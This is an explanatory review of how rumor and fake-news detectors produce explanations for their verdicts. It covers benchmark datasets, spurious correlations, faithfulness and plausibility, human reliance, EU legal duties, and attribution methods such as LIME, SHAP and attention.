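# Explanations in rumor detection and whether they help people judge what is true

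## What is a rumor detector, and what would make it interpretable?

A rumor detector, also called a fake-news classifier or automated fact-checker, is a program that takes a claim circulating online and gives it a verdict, such as true, false or unverified. The usual argument for automating part of fact-checking is that social media produces far more claims than professionals can check by hand. Many detectors now give reasons along with their verdicts, and their developers call them explainable or interpretable, though both words have several meanings.

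Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues (2017), in *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media*, define a rumor as a circulating claim that is unverified when it is posted. It may turn out to be true, or partly or wholly false, or it may never be resolved. Some of the computing literature uses the word only for false claims, a usage they reject. According to the survey *Rumor Detection on Social Media* (2019), some researchers use "rumor detection" to mean picking rumors out from ordinary posts, while others use it to mean deciding whether a rumor is true. Only the second task yields a verdict in the sense above.

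*Detect Rumors in Microblog Posts Using Propagation Structure via Kernel Learning* (Ma, Gao and Wong, 2017) describes a typical case. In November 2016, a Twitter user with about 40 followers posted that buses had brought paid protesters to an anti-Trump demonstration in Austin, Texas. Within a couple of days, people had shared the story over 16,000 times on Twitter and 350,000 times on Facebook. The claim later proved false, but it would have been a rumor while it spread even if it had proved true.

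### Datasets and signals

Rumor detection research often uses two collections of Twitter posts. One is Twitter15, and Ma and colleagues produced its four-label version, which has 1,490 source posts: 374 non-rumors, 370 false rumors, 372 true rumors and 374 unverified rumors. They took each news event's label from debunking sites such as Snopes and applied it to the posts about that event, swapping true and false where a post denied the rumor.

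Journalists labeled the PHEME dataset, which Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015) describe in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*. It covers nine events, including the Sydney siege, the Germanwings crash and a hoax about a footballer with Ebola. They marked which posts were rumors, recorded how each rumor turned out and, where they could, identified the tweet that settled it. The original annotated sample has 330 conversation threads, of which 159 concern true rumors, 68 false ones and 103 unverified ones. Later releases differ in size.

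The easiest signal for a rumor detector to use is the wording of the post, since this requires nothing beyond the text. A classifier learns from labeled examples which words tend to accompany which label. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) point out in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* that surface patterns fail to reveal well-presented misinformation, including machine-generated text.

Wording can also mislead a detector in a cruder way, by revealing which event a post is about. Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, found 80 posts in Twitter15 about the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 are labeled "true", and 78 contain the words "paul walker". If the posts are split at random into training and test sets, the name appears in both, and a detector can score well by learning that "paul walker" goes with "true".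 Wu and Hooi reran eight detectors with no event shared between training and test sets. Accuracy fell from 74.0–89.2% to 30.5–42.8% on Twitter15, where random guessing would get about 25%, and from 58.3–69.2% to 37.3–43.4% on PHEME. The eight detectors are old by now, but the flaw lies in the data and how researchers split it, so a newer detector's high score on a random split is suspect for the same reason.

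Detectors can also use the way a post spreads. The standard representation is the propagation tree, a branching graph with the source post at its root and the replies and reposts as further nodes. In Ma and colleagues' version each node $v$ holds three things: the user $u$ who posted, the content $c$ of the post, and the time $t$ since the source post. They compare two nodes from different trees with

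$$f(v_i, v_j) = e^{-|t_i - t_j|}\,\big(\alpha\, E(u_i,u_j) + (1-\alpha)\, J(c_i,c_j)\big)$$

where $E$ compares the users (followers, verified status and so on), $J$ is the share of words and word pairs that the two posts have in common, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The first factor shrinks the similarity when the posts come at different stages. Their reasoning is that a skeptical question soon after the source post may signal a false rumor, while the same question much later may only mean that the matter is still open. Summing over the best-matching branches gives a similarity between whole trees, and an ordinary classifier labels a new tree by its resemblance to the labeled ones.

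Reply trees are useful to the extent that the people replying know something about whether the rumor is true. In the PHEME threads, Zubiaga and colleagues found that users tended to support every unverified rumor, and became reasonably good at telling true from false only after the rumor had been publicly resolved. Early replies are therefore weak evidence of whether a rumor is true, even if they strongly influence the detector's verdict.

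The remaining signal is outside evidence. The detector retrieves relevant documents from an encyclopedia, a search engine or an official database and compares the claim with them. Guo and colleagues note that most such systems do not check whether their sources are reliable, so "true" means only that the claim agrees with the retrieved documents. For that reason, Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted". This method is harder to use on new rumors because there may be nothing to retrieve yet. In PHEME, the median true rumor took about two hours to resolve, and the median false rumor took more than 14 hours.

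*SARC* (2025), a paper on fake-news detection, sorts detectors differently. It counts outside knowledge as content and puts detectors that use large language models in a separate class. But a language model can analyze wording, replies or retrieved documents, so knowing that a detector uses one isn't enough to identify which signal its verdict is based on.

### Three questions an explanation can answer

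Suppose that an hour after a warehouse fire in the town of Eastbrook, a resident posts, "Don't drink the tap water, the fire got into the supply." A detector labels the post false. A reader who asks why could want any of three things.

**Why did the detector give this verdict?** The answer is a fact about the program. For example, the phrase "tap water" may have been decisive because the training data contained dozens of posts about an old poisoned-water hoax, all labeled "false".

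**Why is the claim false?** Suppose the warehouse is downstream of where the town draws its water, and the utility's samples came back clean. These facts would be true even if the detector had never been built.

**Should I believe the detector this time?** That depends on how accurate it has been on new rumors about events missing from its training data. Based on the accuracies Wu and Hooi measured, the answer for many detectors would be no, or at least not because of the verdict alone. The verdict in this case is right, but the reader still has little reason to rely on it.

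If the samples instead come back contaminated, the claim is true and the detector's verdict is wrong. The detector still relied on the phrase "tap water", so an explanation that names this phrase is still correct. But the question of why the claim is false no longer has an answer. By Guo and colleagues' standard, a good justification must reflect the model's reasoning whether or not the verdict is correct.

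Much confusion comes from answering one of these questions with information that answers another. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, observes that "explanation" in machine learning usually refers to how a model works, not how the world works, and calls the term misleading. A paragraph about the river and the samples looks like an explanation of the program's verdict, but it may explain only why the water is safe and have no connection with how the program reached that verdict.

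Explanations meant to help people decide whether to believe the detector are less common. In a study in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants saw a claim, the evidence, the system's true-or-false prediction, and an explanation of why the system was certain or uncertain. A percentage alone may not serve the same purpose. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checking professionals for *Show Me the Work*, and several found numerical confidence scores unhelpful because they do not describe the quality of the evidence.

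### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

There are two ways to explain why a detector reached its verdict. One is to build an interpretable model, which a person can follow without a second tool to explain it. For Eastbrook, it might be a short list of rules, such as labeling the claim false if the utility has denied it, and otherwise labeling it unverified if more than a third of the replies express doubt. A reader can apply the rules by hand and reach the same verdict. The other way is to keep a model that people cannot follow directly, typically a large neural network, and produce a post-hoc explanation, an account of the verdict after the fact.

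Post-hoc explanations come in several forms. An attribution gives each word, post or feature a score meant to show how much it contributed to the verdict. Some developers use attention weights as these scores. Attention weights are numbers inside the network that determine how strongly one part of the input is mixed into the next step. A natural-language explanation is a written justification, now usually generated by a language model. Tian, Zhang and Lau (2024) state in *CMA-R* that written rationales justify a prediction but do not explain the model's internal decision process.

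Rudin argues for interpretable models wherever the stakes are high. A post-hoc explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it, so if the original is still needed, the explanation must be wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Even an explanation that always gives the same outputs as the model may use different features to reach them. Rudin also argues that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate. A three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool in the US justice system that takes more than 130 inputs.

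Rudin makes the claim about accuracy most firmly for structured data with meaningful features, such as age and number of convictions. It may not carry over fully to rumors, which arrive as free text with a tree of replies. The Eastbrook rule about doubtful replies, for example, needs a model to decide which replies are doubtful, probably a neural network. In that case, readers could follow the rule but not how the network labeled the replies it relies on.

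Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing. One of their examples is attention, which was described that way until later work cast doubt on it. Rumor researchers use the word "interpretable" loosely. For example, Zhan and Cheng (2025) present *CausalMamba* as an interpretable detector because one of its components learns a graph of influence among the tweets. But its verdict comes from a neural network that takes 833 numbers per tweet, which no reader could trace by hand, so by the definition above it is an opaque model with an explanatory component. Practitioners also combine inherently interpretable models with post-hoc methods. In the survey reported in *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, 18 of 43 respondents used inherently interpretable models, and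 nine of those 18 also used post-hoc methods.

### Faithful, plausible, both or neither

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the detector relied on. Plausibility is how right it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on keeping the two separate, and an explanation can be faithful, plausible, both or neither. Here are four versions of the Eastbrook case, all with the verdict "false".

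| Explanation | What the detector relied on | What the reader sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful and plausible | The utility's notice, which it retrieved | The line of the notice that reports clean samples |
| Faithful but implausible | The phrase "tap water" | "Tap water" in yellow highlighting |
| Unfaithful but plausible | The phrase "tap water" | A paragraph about clean samples, which a language model wrote afterwards |
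| Unfaithful and implausible | The phrase "tap water" | Yellow highlighting on "the" and a comma |

The yellow highlight on "tap water" is accurate, even though it looks like a malfunction, and it shows the reader that the verdict is based on almost nothing. An explanation of the Paul Walker posts that highlighted only the actor's name would be valuable for the same reason. The paragraph about clean samples is more comfortable to read but hides the problem completely. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who believes that an explanation reflects how a model predicted reoffending, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, describe the explanations that language models give for their own outputs as "highly plausible, questionably faithful", which would put many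 current systems at risk of being plausible but unfaithful.

A reader can't tell which row an explanation belongs in just by looking at it. Anyone who could see that it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. An intervention can help, by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed to see what the change causes. For example, one could replace only "tap water" with "drinking water" in the post and check whether the verdict changes. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that strict faithfulness can't be achieved and would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

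An explanation can help people decide whether to believe a rumor detector without giving a true account of why the detector reached its verdict, so checking whether explanations help people doesn't establish that they are accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the highlighted punctuation, so they accept more of the correct outputs. They do better at their task even though the highlighting never shows why the system produced its output.

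### Relying on a verdict

Reliance is what people do with the verdict, not how much they say they trust it. Researchers often measure it by asking people for a judgment, showing them the system's advice, and counting how often they switch to match it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this the switch fraction. Overreliance is accepting the detector's verdict when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, also counts it as overreliance when people hand a decision to a system that should not be making it. Underreliance is rejecting a verdict that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right verdicts and rejecting wrong ones, which requires the reader to tell them apart.

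A total score can hide all of this. Suppose a detector judges 100 claims as true or false and gets 80 right. A reader who accepts every verdict also gets 80 right, but overrelies on the detector for all 20 mistakes. Another reader who catches 10 of the mistakes but rejects 10 correct verdicts gets 80 right too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes the related point that people who accept every output of an accurate system may perform well but are only complying. An experiment on explanations therefore has to report readers' results separately for the detector's right and wrong verdicts.

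It also needs a verdict-only condition, a group that sees the detector's label without any explanation. Suppose the Eastbrook water really is contaminated, the detector labels the warning false, and 60 of 100 readers accept the label after reading an explanation. If 40 of 100 would have accepted the label alone, the explanation probably did harm, but if 75 would have, it probably did some good.

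## Who wants explanations from a rumor detector, and what for?

People read a rumor detector's explanations for different reasons. Readers want to know whether to believe a post, and professional fact-checkers want to know whether to publish a verdict on it. Moderators and engineers want to find the detector's mistakes, and someone whose post a platform has removed wants grounds for an appeal. An explanation that works for one purpose can be useless or harmful for another.

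### How the same explanation can help one person and mislead another

In the Eastbrook water example, the detector labels the warning false because it contains the phrase "tap water", and a language model then writes a paragraph about the utility's clean samples. The paragraph is plausible but unfaithful, because it doesn't give the detector's actual reason for the label.

An explanation that cites water samples may be all a resident needs to decide whether to drink the water. If the samples really are clean and the resident can look them up, they end up with a true belief and a good reason for it, and how the program reached its verdict hardly matters to them. But a language model can write an equally fluent explanation for a wrong verdict. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, found that explanations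 can lead crowdworkers to trust a system blindly when it is wrong. So readers need reasons they can check against an outside source, and some idea of how often the detector fails on similar claims.

Moderators decide what happens to individual posts, and engineers look for patterns in the detector's mistakes. The explanatory paragraph misleads both. A moderator who reads about the samples will assume that the detector consulted the utility, and may approve the removal without looking further. An engineer who reads a few hundred such sensible paragraphs will conclude that the detector handles evidence well. Yellow highlighting on "tap water" would have pointed the engineer to the old hoax posts in the training data. The engineer could then add some true warnings about tap water, retrain the detector and see whether the problem goes away. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models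 with Varied Explanations* warns that unfaithful explanations can hide failures of this kind.

Suppose another resident posts, "The tap water is fine, the samples came back clean." The detector labels this post false too, because it contains the words "tap water," and the platform removes it. If the platform gives the author the paragraph about clean samples as the reason, the author has nothing to dispute, because the paragraph agrees with the post. The author's real complaint is that the software reacted to two words, but the explanation doesn't show that this happened.

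An author who posted a warning is in a slightly better position. They could pay for a laboratory test, and a human reviewer might restore the post if the test found contamination. But the author still wouldn't know why the detector flagged it, and the next person to mention tap water could have their post removed too.

### What fact-checkers ask for

The needs of professional fact-checkers fall somewhere between those of readers and engineers. They want to know whether a claim is true, but they also have to defend their answer in public. Warren and colleagues interviewed ten fact-checkers working on five continents in mid-2024 and found that what they wanted from a tool depended on the stage of their work.

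Most of them cared little about how a tool picks out claims worth checking. A bad suggestion does them little harm, and they can compare several tools. One Nigerian journalist guessed that a tool for monitoring live debates flagged superlatives and sentences containing figures, and this guess was enough to help decide how to use the tool.

They became more demanding when a tool supplied evidence. One American journalist would click through to every source to check that it supported what the tool had written. Fact-checkers also prefer primary sources, such as court documents, official statistics and original recordings, while automated systems tend to use news articles, Wikipedia and existing fact-checks. A detector's explanation can therefore be faithful and still be no use to them. For example, it may correctly report that the detector relied on a newspaper's account of the Eastbrook samples,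 but a fact-checker will still want the utility's own results.

For the verdict itself, nine of the ten said they needed to verify the tool's work, and nine said they needed to replicate it. They wanted to know which databases the tool searched, which search terms it used and why it chose some sources over others, so that they and their readers could repeat the steps. One Polish fact-checker's organization avoids paid AI-recognition tools because readers couldn't use them to check the result.

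Technical detail did not meet this need. The American journalist recalled a tool that linked to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which was admirably open but meant nothing to her. She would rather have read that the tool had searched an account's tweets from the past 12 months and filtered them by certain keywords. Seven of the ten did want to know about a system's origins, especially its training data, partly because they had seen tools fail on languages and accents that the data probably underrepresented.

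They also wanted to know why the tool was uncertain. Another Polish fact-checker said it would be useful to learn, for example, that the tool is only 70% sure because the report it found is by a scientist who has often had papers retracted. The fact-checker would then know what to investigate next.

The ten people Warren and colleagues interviewed disagreed about faithfulness, or whether an explanation has to match the tool's inner workings. Three would have welcomed an explanation that didn't, if it was easy to pass on to readers, while the American journalist worried that the tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". The sample is small, all the interviews were in English, and people's stated preferences are weak evidence of what would improve their work. Both positions make sense, because a fact-checker who can repeat a search will learn whether the claim is true even if the tool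 never ran that search, but won't learn whether to rely on the tool next time.

People's explanations don't fully record how they reached their conclusions either. The interviewees acknowledged that research can be chaotic and that their published articles leave out some of the steps. They promise readers a way to reach the verdict that anyone can follow, whether or not they reached it that way themselves.

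### What European law requires

Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, a company that removes, hides or demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the company's terms must generally send the author a clear and specific statement of reasons. False claims are often legal, so a company that acts against a rumor will usually be enforcing its own terms, and must then explain which term the post breaks and why. It must also give the facts and circumstances it relied on, disclose any automation it used to find the post or make the decision, and tell the author how to seek redress. Article 17 doesn't mention warning labels, so it is less clear what a company must tell an author when it only attaches a verdict to the post.

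The duty to disclose automated means is fairly weak. A platform could probably meet it by stating that software flagged the post, without revealing which words or replies led to the verdict. The duty to give the facts relied on is more demanding. If software removed the Eastbrook post automatically because of the phrase "tap water", an explanatory paragraph about samples would list facts that played no part in the decision. But if a moderator read that paragraph, believed it and removed the post for that reason, it would arguably be an accurate statement of the moderator's reasons and so meet the duty, even though it misstates why the software flagged the post.

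Under Article 20, online platforms, except small ones, must let authors complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months after the decision. Platforms must reverse the decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. They can't decide complaints solely by automated means, so they can't rely on a detector alone to decide an appeal against its own verdict. Human review protects authors less if the reviewer sees only the verdict and the paragraph that misled the moderator.

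Researchers sometimes cite the EU's AI Act as a reason to build explanations into detectors. Schmitt and colleagues state that it mandates meaningful explanations for users in fact-checking, and that disinformation detectors would fall into its "limited and high-risk categories". They wrote this when the EU's institutions had only provisionally agreed on the law. The final text doesn't support the claim for most rumor detectors.

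Two articles of the Act deal with explanation, and both apply to high-risk systems. Article 13 requires providers to make such systems transparent enough for the organizations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it properly, but it gives readers and authors nothing directly. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, that article lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and a platform could argue that the Digital Services Act does.

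Whether a rumor detector is high-risk depends mainly on Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, and fact-checking and content moderation are not among its eight areas. The closest entry is point 8(b), which covers systems meant to influence elections, referendums or how people vote. Whether a system falls under this point depends on the purpose its provider specifies, not on its actual effect on voters. The Commission's examples include systems that target political advertisements, chatbots that promote a candidate and applications that recommend a party. A politically neutral chatbot that tells people where and when to vote is not covered.

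By this reasoning, an ordinary rumor detector is not high-risk, even if its verdicts happen to change some votes. A detector might be high-risk if a campaign commissioned it to discredit an opponent's claims before an election. Annex III also covers some systems that help police evaluate the reliability of evidence or help judges research facts, so the same software could become high-risk if its provider sold it for those purposes. The guidelines are still a draft, but the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that an amending law of July 2026 left the substance of Annex III unchanged.

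That amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed Article 13 for systems on the Annex III list from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The delay doesn't cover Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so on paper the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. But the EU also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before those rules apply.

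The Act's "limited-risk" duties don't oblige a provider to explain its detector's verdict either. They mostly concern telling people that they are dealing with a machine or with machine-made content. A provider whose detector writes its explanations with a language model may have to mark the text as artificially generated, and providers with older systems had until December 2, 2026 to comply. For AI inside the largest platforms, the amending law makes the Digital Services Act's risk assessments and audits the first point of scrutiny. So in late 2026, an author in the EU who wants to know why a platform removed a post should look to the Digital Services Act.

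### Should the detector be opaque in the first place?

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin advises using an interpretable model instead of trying to explain an opaque one afterwards. When engineers use explanations to find errors in an opaque detector, the fault may lie in the detector or in the explanation, so they have to debug both. With an interpretable model, they can inspect the steps that produced the verdict.

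Rudin also argues that a suitable interpretable model is likely to exist. For many datasets, many different models fit about equally well, and if there are enough of them, people can probably understand at least one. For certain high-stakes decisions, Rudin suggests that nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs as well. A milder rule would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Under either rule, developers would have to show that using an opaque model has some benefit.

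The usual reply is that a more complex model does help where language is involved. A short list of rules can count question marks and followers, but it can't tell a sincere warning from a joke, or a post that spreads a rumor from one that quotes it to deny it. The same problem recurs across hundreds of replies, whose order and timing may also matter. Warren and colleagues offer some support for this view, noting that attempts to make language systems reason in explicit logical steps have succeeded only in tightly controlled settings with artificial data.

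The accuracy figures also seem to favor the reply, but they are poor evidence of what opaque models would add on a new rumor. On Twitter15, Ma and colleagues reported about 45% accuracy for a decision tree that used hand-designed features and 75% for their method of comparing whole propagation trees. They split the posts at random, and Wu and Hooi's tests showed how far such scores can fall on new events. The decision tree might have done worse on new events too, so this doesn't show that simple models are as good.

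One compromise is to keep a readable rule like the one for Eastbrook and use neural networks only for the small reading tasks within it. A moderator could check the networks' answers against the utility's notice and a sample of the replies, and an author could do the same and dispute a particular answer. But this approach loses whatever a larger model might have picked up from the whole conversation, and the rule will give bad verdicts if the networks' answers are wrong.

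That loss is easier to justify when the verdict can get someone's post removed than when it only gives a reader a second opinion. A reader can often check the claim without knowing how the detector works, but an author who wants to show that the platform removed a post for a bad reason has to know the reason.

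## How do detectors produce explanations?

Methods for explaining a rumor detector's verdict fall into two broad groups. Some score how much each part of the input, such as a word, a reply or a detail about the speaker, contributed to the verdict. Others gather material about the claim, such as similar past rumors or news reports, and show it to the reader. Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026), in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, describe a shift from highlighted words toward justifications written by a language model, although the older methods are still in use.

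### Scoring words by deleting them

The simplest attributions need only arithmetic. For example, a detector might score the Eastbrook post, "Don't drink the tap water, the fire got into the supply", on just three words. It adds 1.2 for "tap" and 0.8 for "water", subtracts 0.5 for "fire", and subtracts another 0.5 from every post. It labels a post "false" if the score is above zero and "true" if it is below. The full post scores 1.2 + 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, so the verdict is "false". A standard formula, $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, converts this score to a 73% probability that the post is false. Deleting one word at a time gives the following results.

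| Words left in the post | Score | Probability of "false" | Attribution of the deleted word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tap, water, fire | 1.0 | 73% | |
| water, fire | −0.2 | 45% | "tap": +1.2 |
| tap, fire | 0.2 | 55% | "water": +0.8 |
| tap, water | 1.5 | 82% | "fire": −0.5 |

The word "tap" contributed most to the "false" verdict, which changes to "true" without it. "Fire" counted against the verdict. These numbers fully explain why the detector called the post false, but they are not evidence of whether the water is safe. They also don't measure how often the detector is right, though a reader who sees that the verdict depends on the word "tap" has good reason to distrust it.

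Each attribution here equals the word's weight because the words contribute independently, which they usually don't in a neural network. Suppose another detector adds 2 points only if "tap" and "water" both appear, and always subtracts 1. The post again scores 1, but deleting either word now lowers the score by 2. The two attributions therefore add up to 4, even though the pair contributed only 2 points. Three widely used methods handle this problem differently.

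**LIME** deletes many words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed making thousands of copies of a text with random words missing and running the model on each copy. LIME then fits a simple linear formula, like that of the three-word detector, to the results. It chooses the weights that minimize

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the model's output for the altered text $z$, and $g(z')$ is the formula's output given which words remain. The factor $\pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$ gives less weight to copies that are far from the original text $x$, where $D$ is the distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. A limit on the number of words keeps the result readable. For the detector that reacts to the pair, LIME would give each word between 1 and 2 points, depending on how heavily it discounts copies that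 lack both.

**SHAP** borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It starts from a baseline, such as the text with every word removed, and adds the words back one at a time. A word's attribution is the average change in the output from adding it, across every possible order. In the pair example, adding the second word raises the output by the full 2 points, whichever word it is, so each word averages 1 and the total is correct. The exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the words, more than a million for a 20-word post, so in practice the software approximates it.

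**Integrated gradients** requires access to the inside of the network. A gradient measures how much the output would change if one input number changed very slightly. The method moves from a baseline $x'$, often all zeros, to the actual input $x$ and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

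Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. If the pair detector multiplies two numbers, each 1 when its word is present and 0 when it is absent, this method also gives each word 1 point.

Siwek and colleagues applied all three methods to fake-news classifiers and found that they differed only moderately on the same model. They used nearly 45,000 articles, and all the true ones came from Reuters. A detector could therefore do well by recognizing Reuters' house style, and an accurate attribution would then highlight stock phrases that have nothing to do with whether an article is true.

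Attributions have exposed shortcuts of this kind. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The flaw resembles the one in the Paul Walker tweets. In *Is it Fake?* (2021), LIME showed that a classifier for South African disinformation relied on the presence and number of certain keywords and gave too little weight to context.

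Ordinary readers typically see colored words. *FNDEX* (2024), for example, used orange for words that pushed the verdict toward "fake" and blue for words that pushed it toward "real". Colored words are less useful to ordinary readers than to engineers. In *A New cross-domain strategy based XAI models for fake news detection* (2023), a detector correctly labeled a claim about bleach and the coronavirus as fake, with "consuming", "bleach", "kill" and "virus" as the contributing words, but a true warning against drinking bleach could contain all four. *COVIDFakeExplainer* (2023) put SHAP scores into a web tool for the public, but Sallami and Aïmeur (2026) argue that such technical explanations often alienate non-experts.

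Because LIME deletes words at random, two runs on the same post can highlight different words. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that researchers have documented this instability. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear formula if the model behaves in a strongly nonlinear way even close to the original text. They suggested showing users LIME's estimate of how badly its formula fits.

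### Attention over sentences and comments

A detector's own attention weights seemed to offer explanations without a separate tool. Shu, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *dEFEND*, built an influential early example. It takes a news article and the comments that people posted about it, and turns each sentence and each comment into a vector, or list of numbers. With the sentence vectors as the columns of a matrix $S$ and the comment vectors as the columns of $C$, the network computes

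$$F = \tanh(C^\top W_l S)$$

Each entry of $F$ measures how strongly one comment relates to one sentence. The network learns $W_l$, and the other matrices marked $W$, during training. It then calculates the attention weights of the sentences:

$$H^s = \tanh\big(W_s S + (W_c C)F\big), \qquad a^s = \text{softmax}(w_{hs}^\top H^s)$$

The softmax function makes all the weights positive and scales them to add up to 1. Because $F$ appears in the formula, a sentence's weight depends partly on the comments related to it. The same calculation with the roles reversed gives the comments their weights. The network then multiplies each sentence vector by its weight and adds up the results, does the same for the comments, and computes the verdict from the two totals. The reader sees the sentences and comments with the highest weights.

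One article claimed that the Obama administration had granted citizenship to 2,500 Iranians as part of the nuclear deal. The comment with the highest attention weight, 0.0160, objected that a president has no power to grant citizenship. A meaningless fragment, "Walkaway from their", had a weight of 0.0080, while a complete comment expressing alarm at the story had 0.0051. Since the weights add up to 1, they must have been spread over at least 63 comments. More than 98% of the attention went to comments other than the one that looks like the explanation.

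Shu and colleagues tested the explanations on 50 fake articles. They showed crowdworkers the top five comments from their detector alongside the top five from an earlier one, and workers preferred the new detector's list in 98 of 150 judgments. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible to people. Researchers dispute whether attention weights show what a detector relied on, and this test does not address that question.

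The weight is meant to help explain why the detector gave its verdict, while the comment about presidential powers is a stranger's argument that the claim is false, and it might be mistaken. A new rumor may have no such comment, since Zubiaga and colleagues found that people tend to support unresolved rumors.

Chen, Wang and Subbalakshmi (2020) extended the idea in *Explainable Rumor Detection Using Inter and Intra-Feature Attention Networks* by giving attention weights to whole groups of features: the text, measures of writing style, and user profiles. A reader could see which group had the most weight and which features mattered within it. On PHEME, the combined detector was 55.1% accurate, compared with 51.1% for labeling every rumor "true". The detector's lead was wider on a measure that counts all three labels equally. *EMIF* (2024) still used attention between sentences and comments,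 and presented the weights as a way to make the detector interpretable.

### Displays that combine several kinds of features

Yang, Pentyala and colleagues (2019), in *XFake*, put several explanations on one screen. They trained their system on political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and it combines three separate detectors:

- One uses details such as the speaker, subject and context. Yang and colleagues trained a neural network on these and then trained 80 decision trees to imitate it, because a person can follow a tree from branch to branch.
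- Another uses the wording and highlights words according to their attention weights.
- The last uses eight features of style, such as the proportion of adjectives and whether the statement contains an exclamation mark. To measure a feature's importance, the system replaces its value with random noise and records how much the prediction changes.

In one demonstration, a user submits a statement and the detector gives a 76% probability that it is fake. A bar chart shows that the statement's text mattered more than the speaker or context. The detector highlights the words "invited" and "Russia", and another chart shows that the proportions of proper nouns, adjectives and other nouns pushed the result toward "fake". The user can also view the detector's 80 decision trees and similar statements from the training data.

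These explanations address why the system gave its verdict. In tests with 147 people, Yang and colleagues found that the explanations helped users predict what the system would do but took them longer to review. However, the display makes weak signals look as solid as strong ones. On data with about equal numbers of true and false statements, the style detector was 53.2% accurate, barely better than chance, while the other two detectors were 67.1% and 67.3% accurate. Yet the style detector supplied 28% of the final score and had its own chart. Showing its accuracy beside that chart would have helped readers decide how much to believe it.

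### Highlighting words across a propagation tree

Many detectors process the whole propagation tree with a graph neural network. The network turns each post into a vector, repeatedly mixes it with the vectors of neighboring posts, and uses the result to score each label. Explanation methods for these networks have usually scored whole posts or the links between them, so they don't show readers what in a post mattered.

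Chin and Lee (2025), in *Contrastive Token-level Explanations for Graph-based Rumour Detection*, score individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their method starts with the score for the detector's chosen label and works backward through the network, dividing the score at each step among the units that produced it:

$$r_j = \sum_k r_k\,\frac{c_{jk}}{\epsilon + \sum_i c_{ik}}$$

Here $r_k$ is the share already assigned to unit $k$, and $c_{jk}$ is the contribution to $k$ from unit $j$ in the previous layer, which is the activity of $j$ times the strength of the connection. The sum over $i$ covers every unit that fed into $k$, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the division stable. If unit $k$ has a share of 1 and received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, those units get 0.75 and 0.25. Repeating this step back to the input gives every token in every post a score.

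The method then compares labels, which is why Chin and Lee call it contrastive. Suppose a reply under the Eastbrook post reads "source??", and the question marks raised the scores for both "false" and "unverified". The method deletes them and runs the detector again. If the score for "false" drops by 0.2 and the score for "unverified" by 0.6, the question marks supported "unverified" more, so they don't belong in an explanation of why the detector chose "false". The reader sees the tree with the more important posts in darker blue. Within the posts, blue marks tokens that supported only the chosen label, green marks those that supported several labels but the chosen one most, and red marks those that counted against it.

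Chin and Lee tested the method on three detectors and three datasets. Deleting the highest-scoring tokens changed the verdict in 11% to 67% of cases on average, depending on the detector and dataset. When they scored whole posts with the same backward calculation and deleted the highest-scoring ones, the verdict changed in at most 8% of cases.

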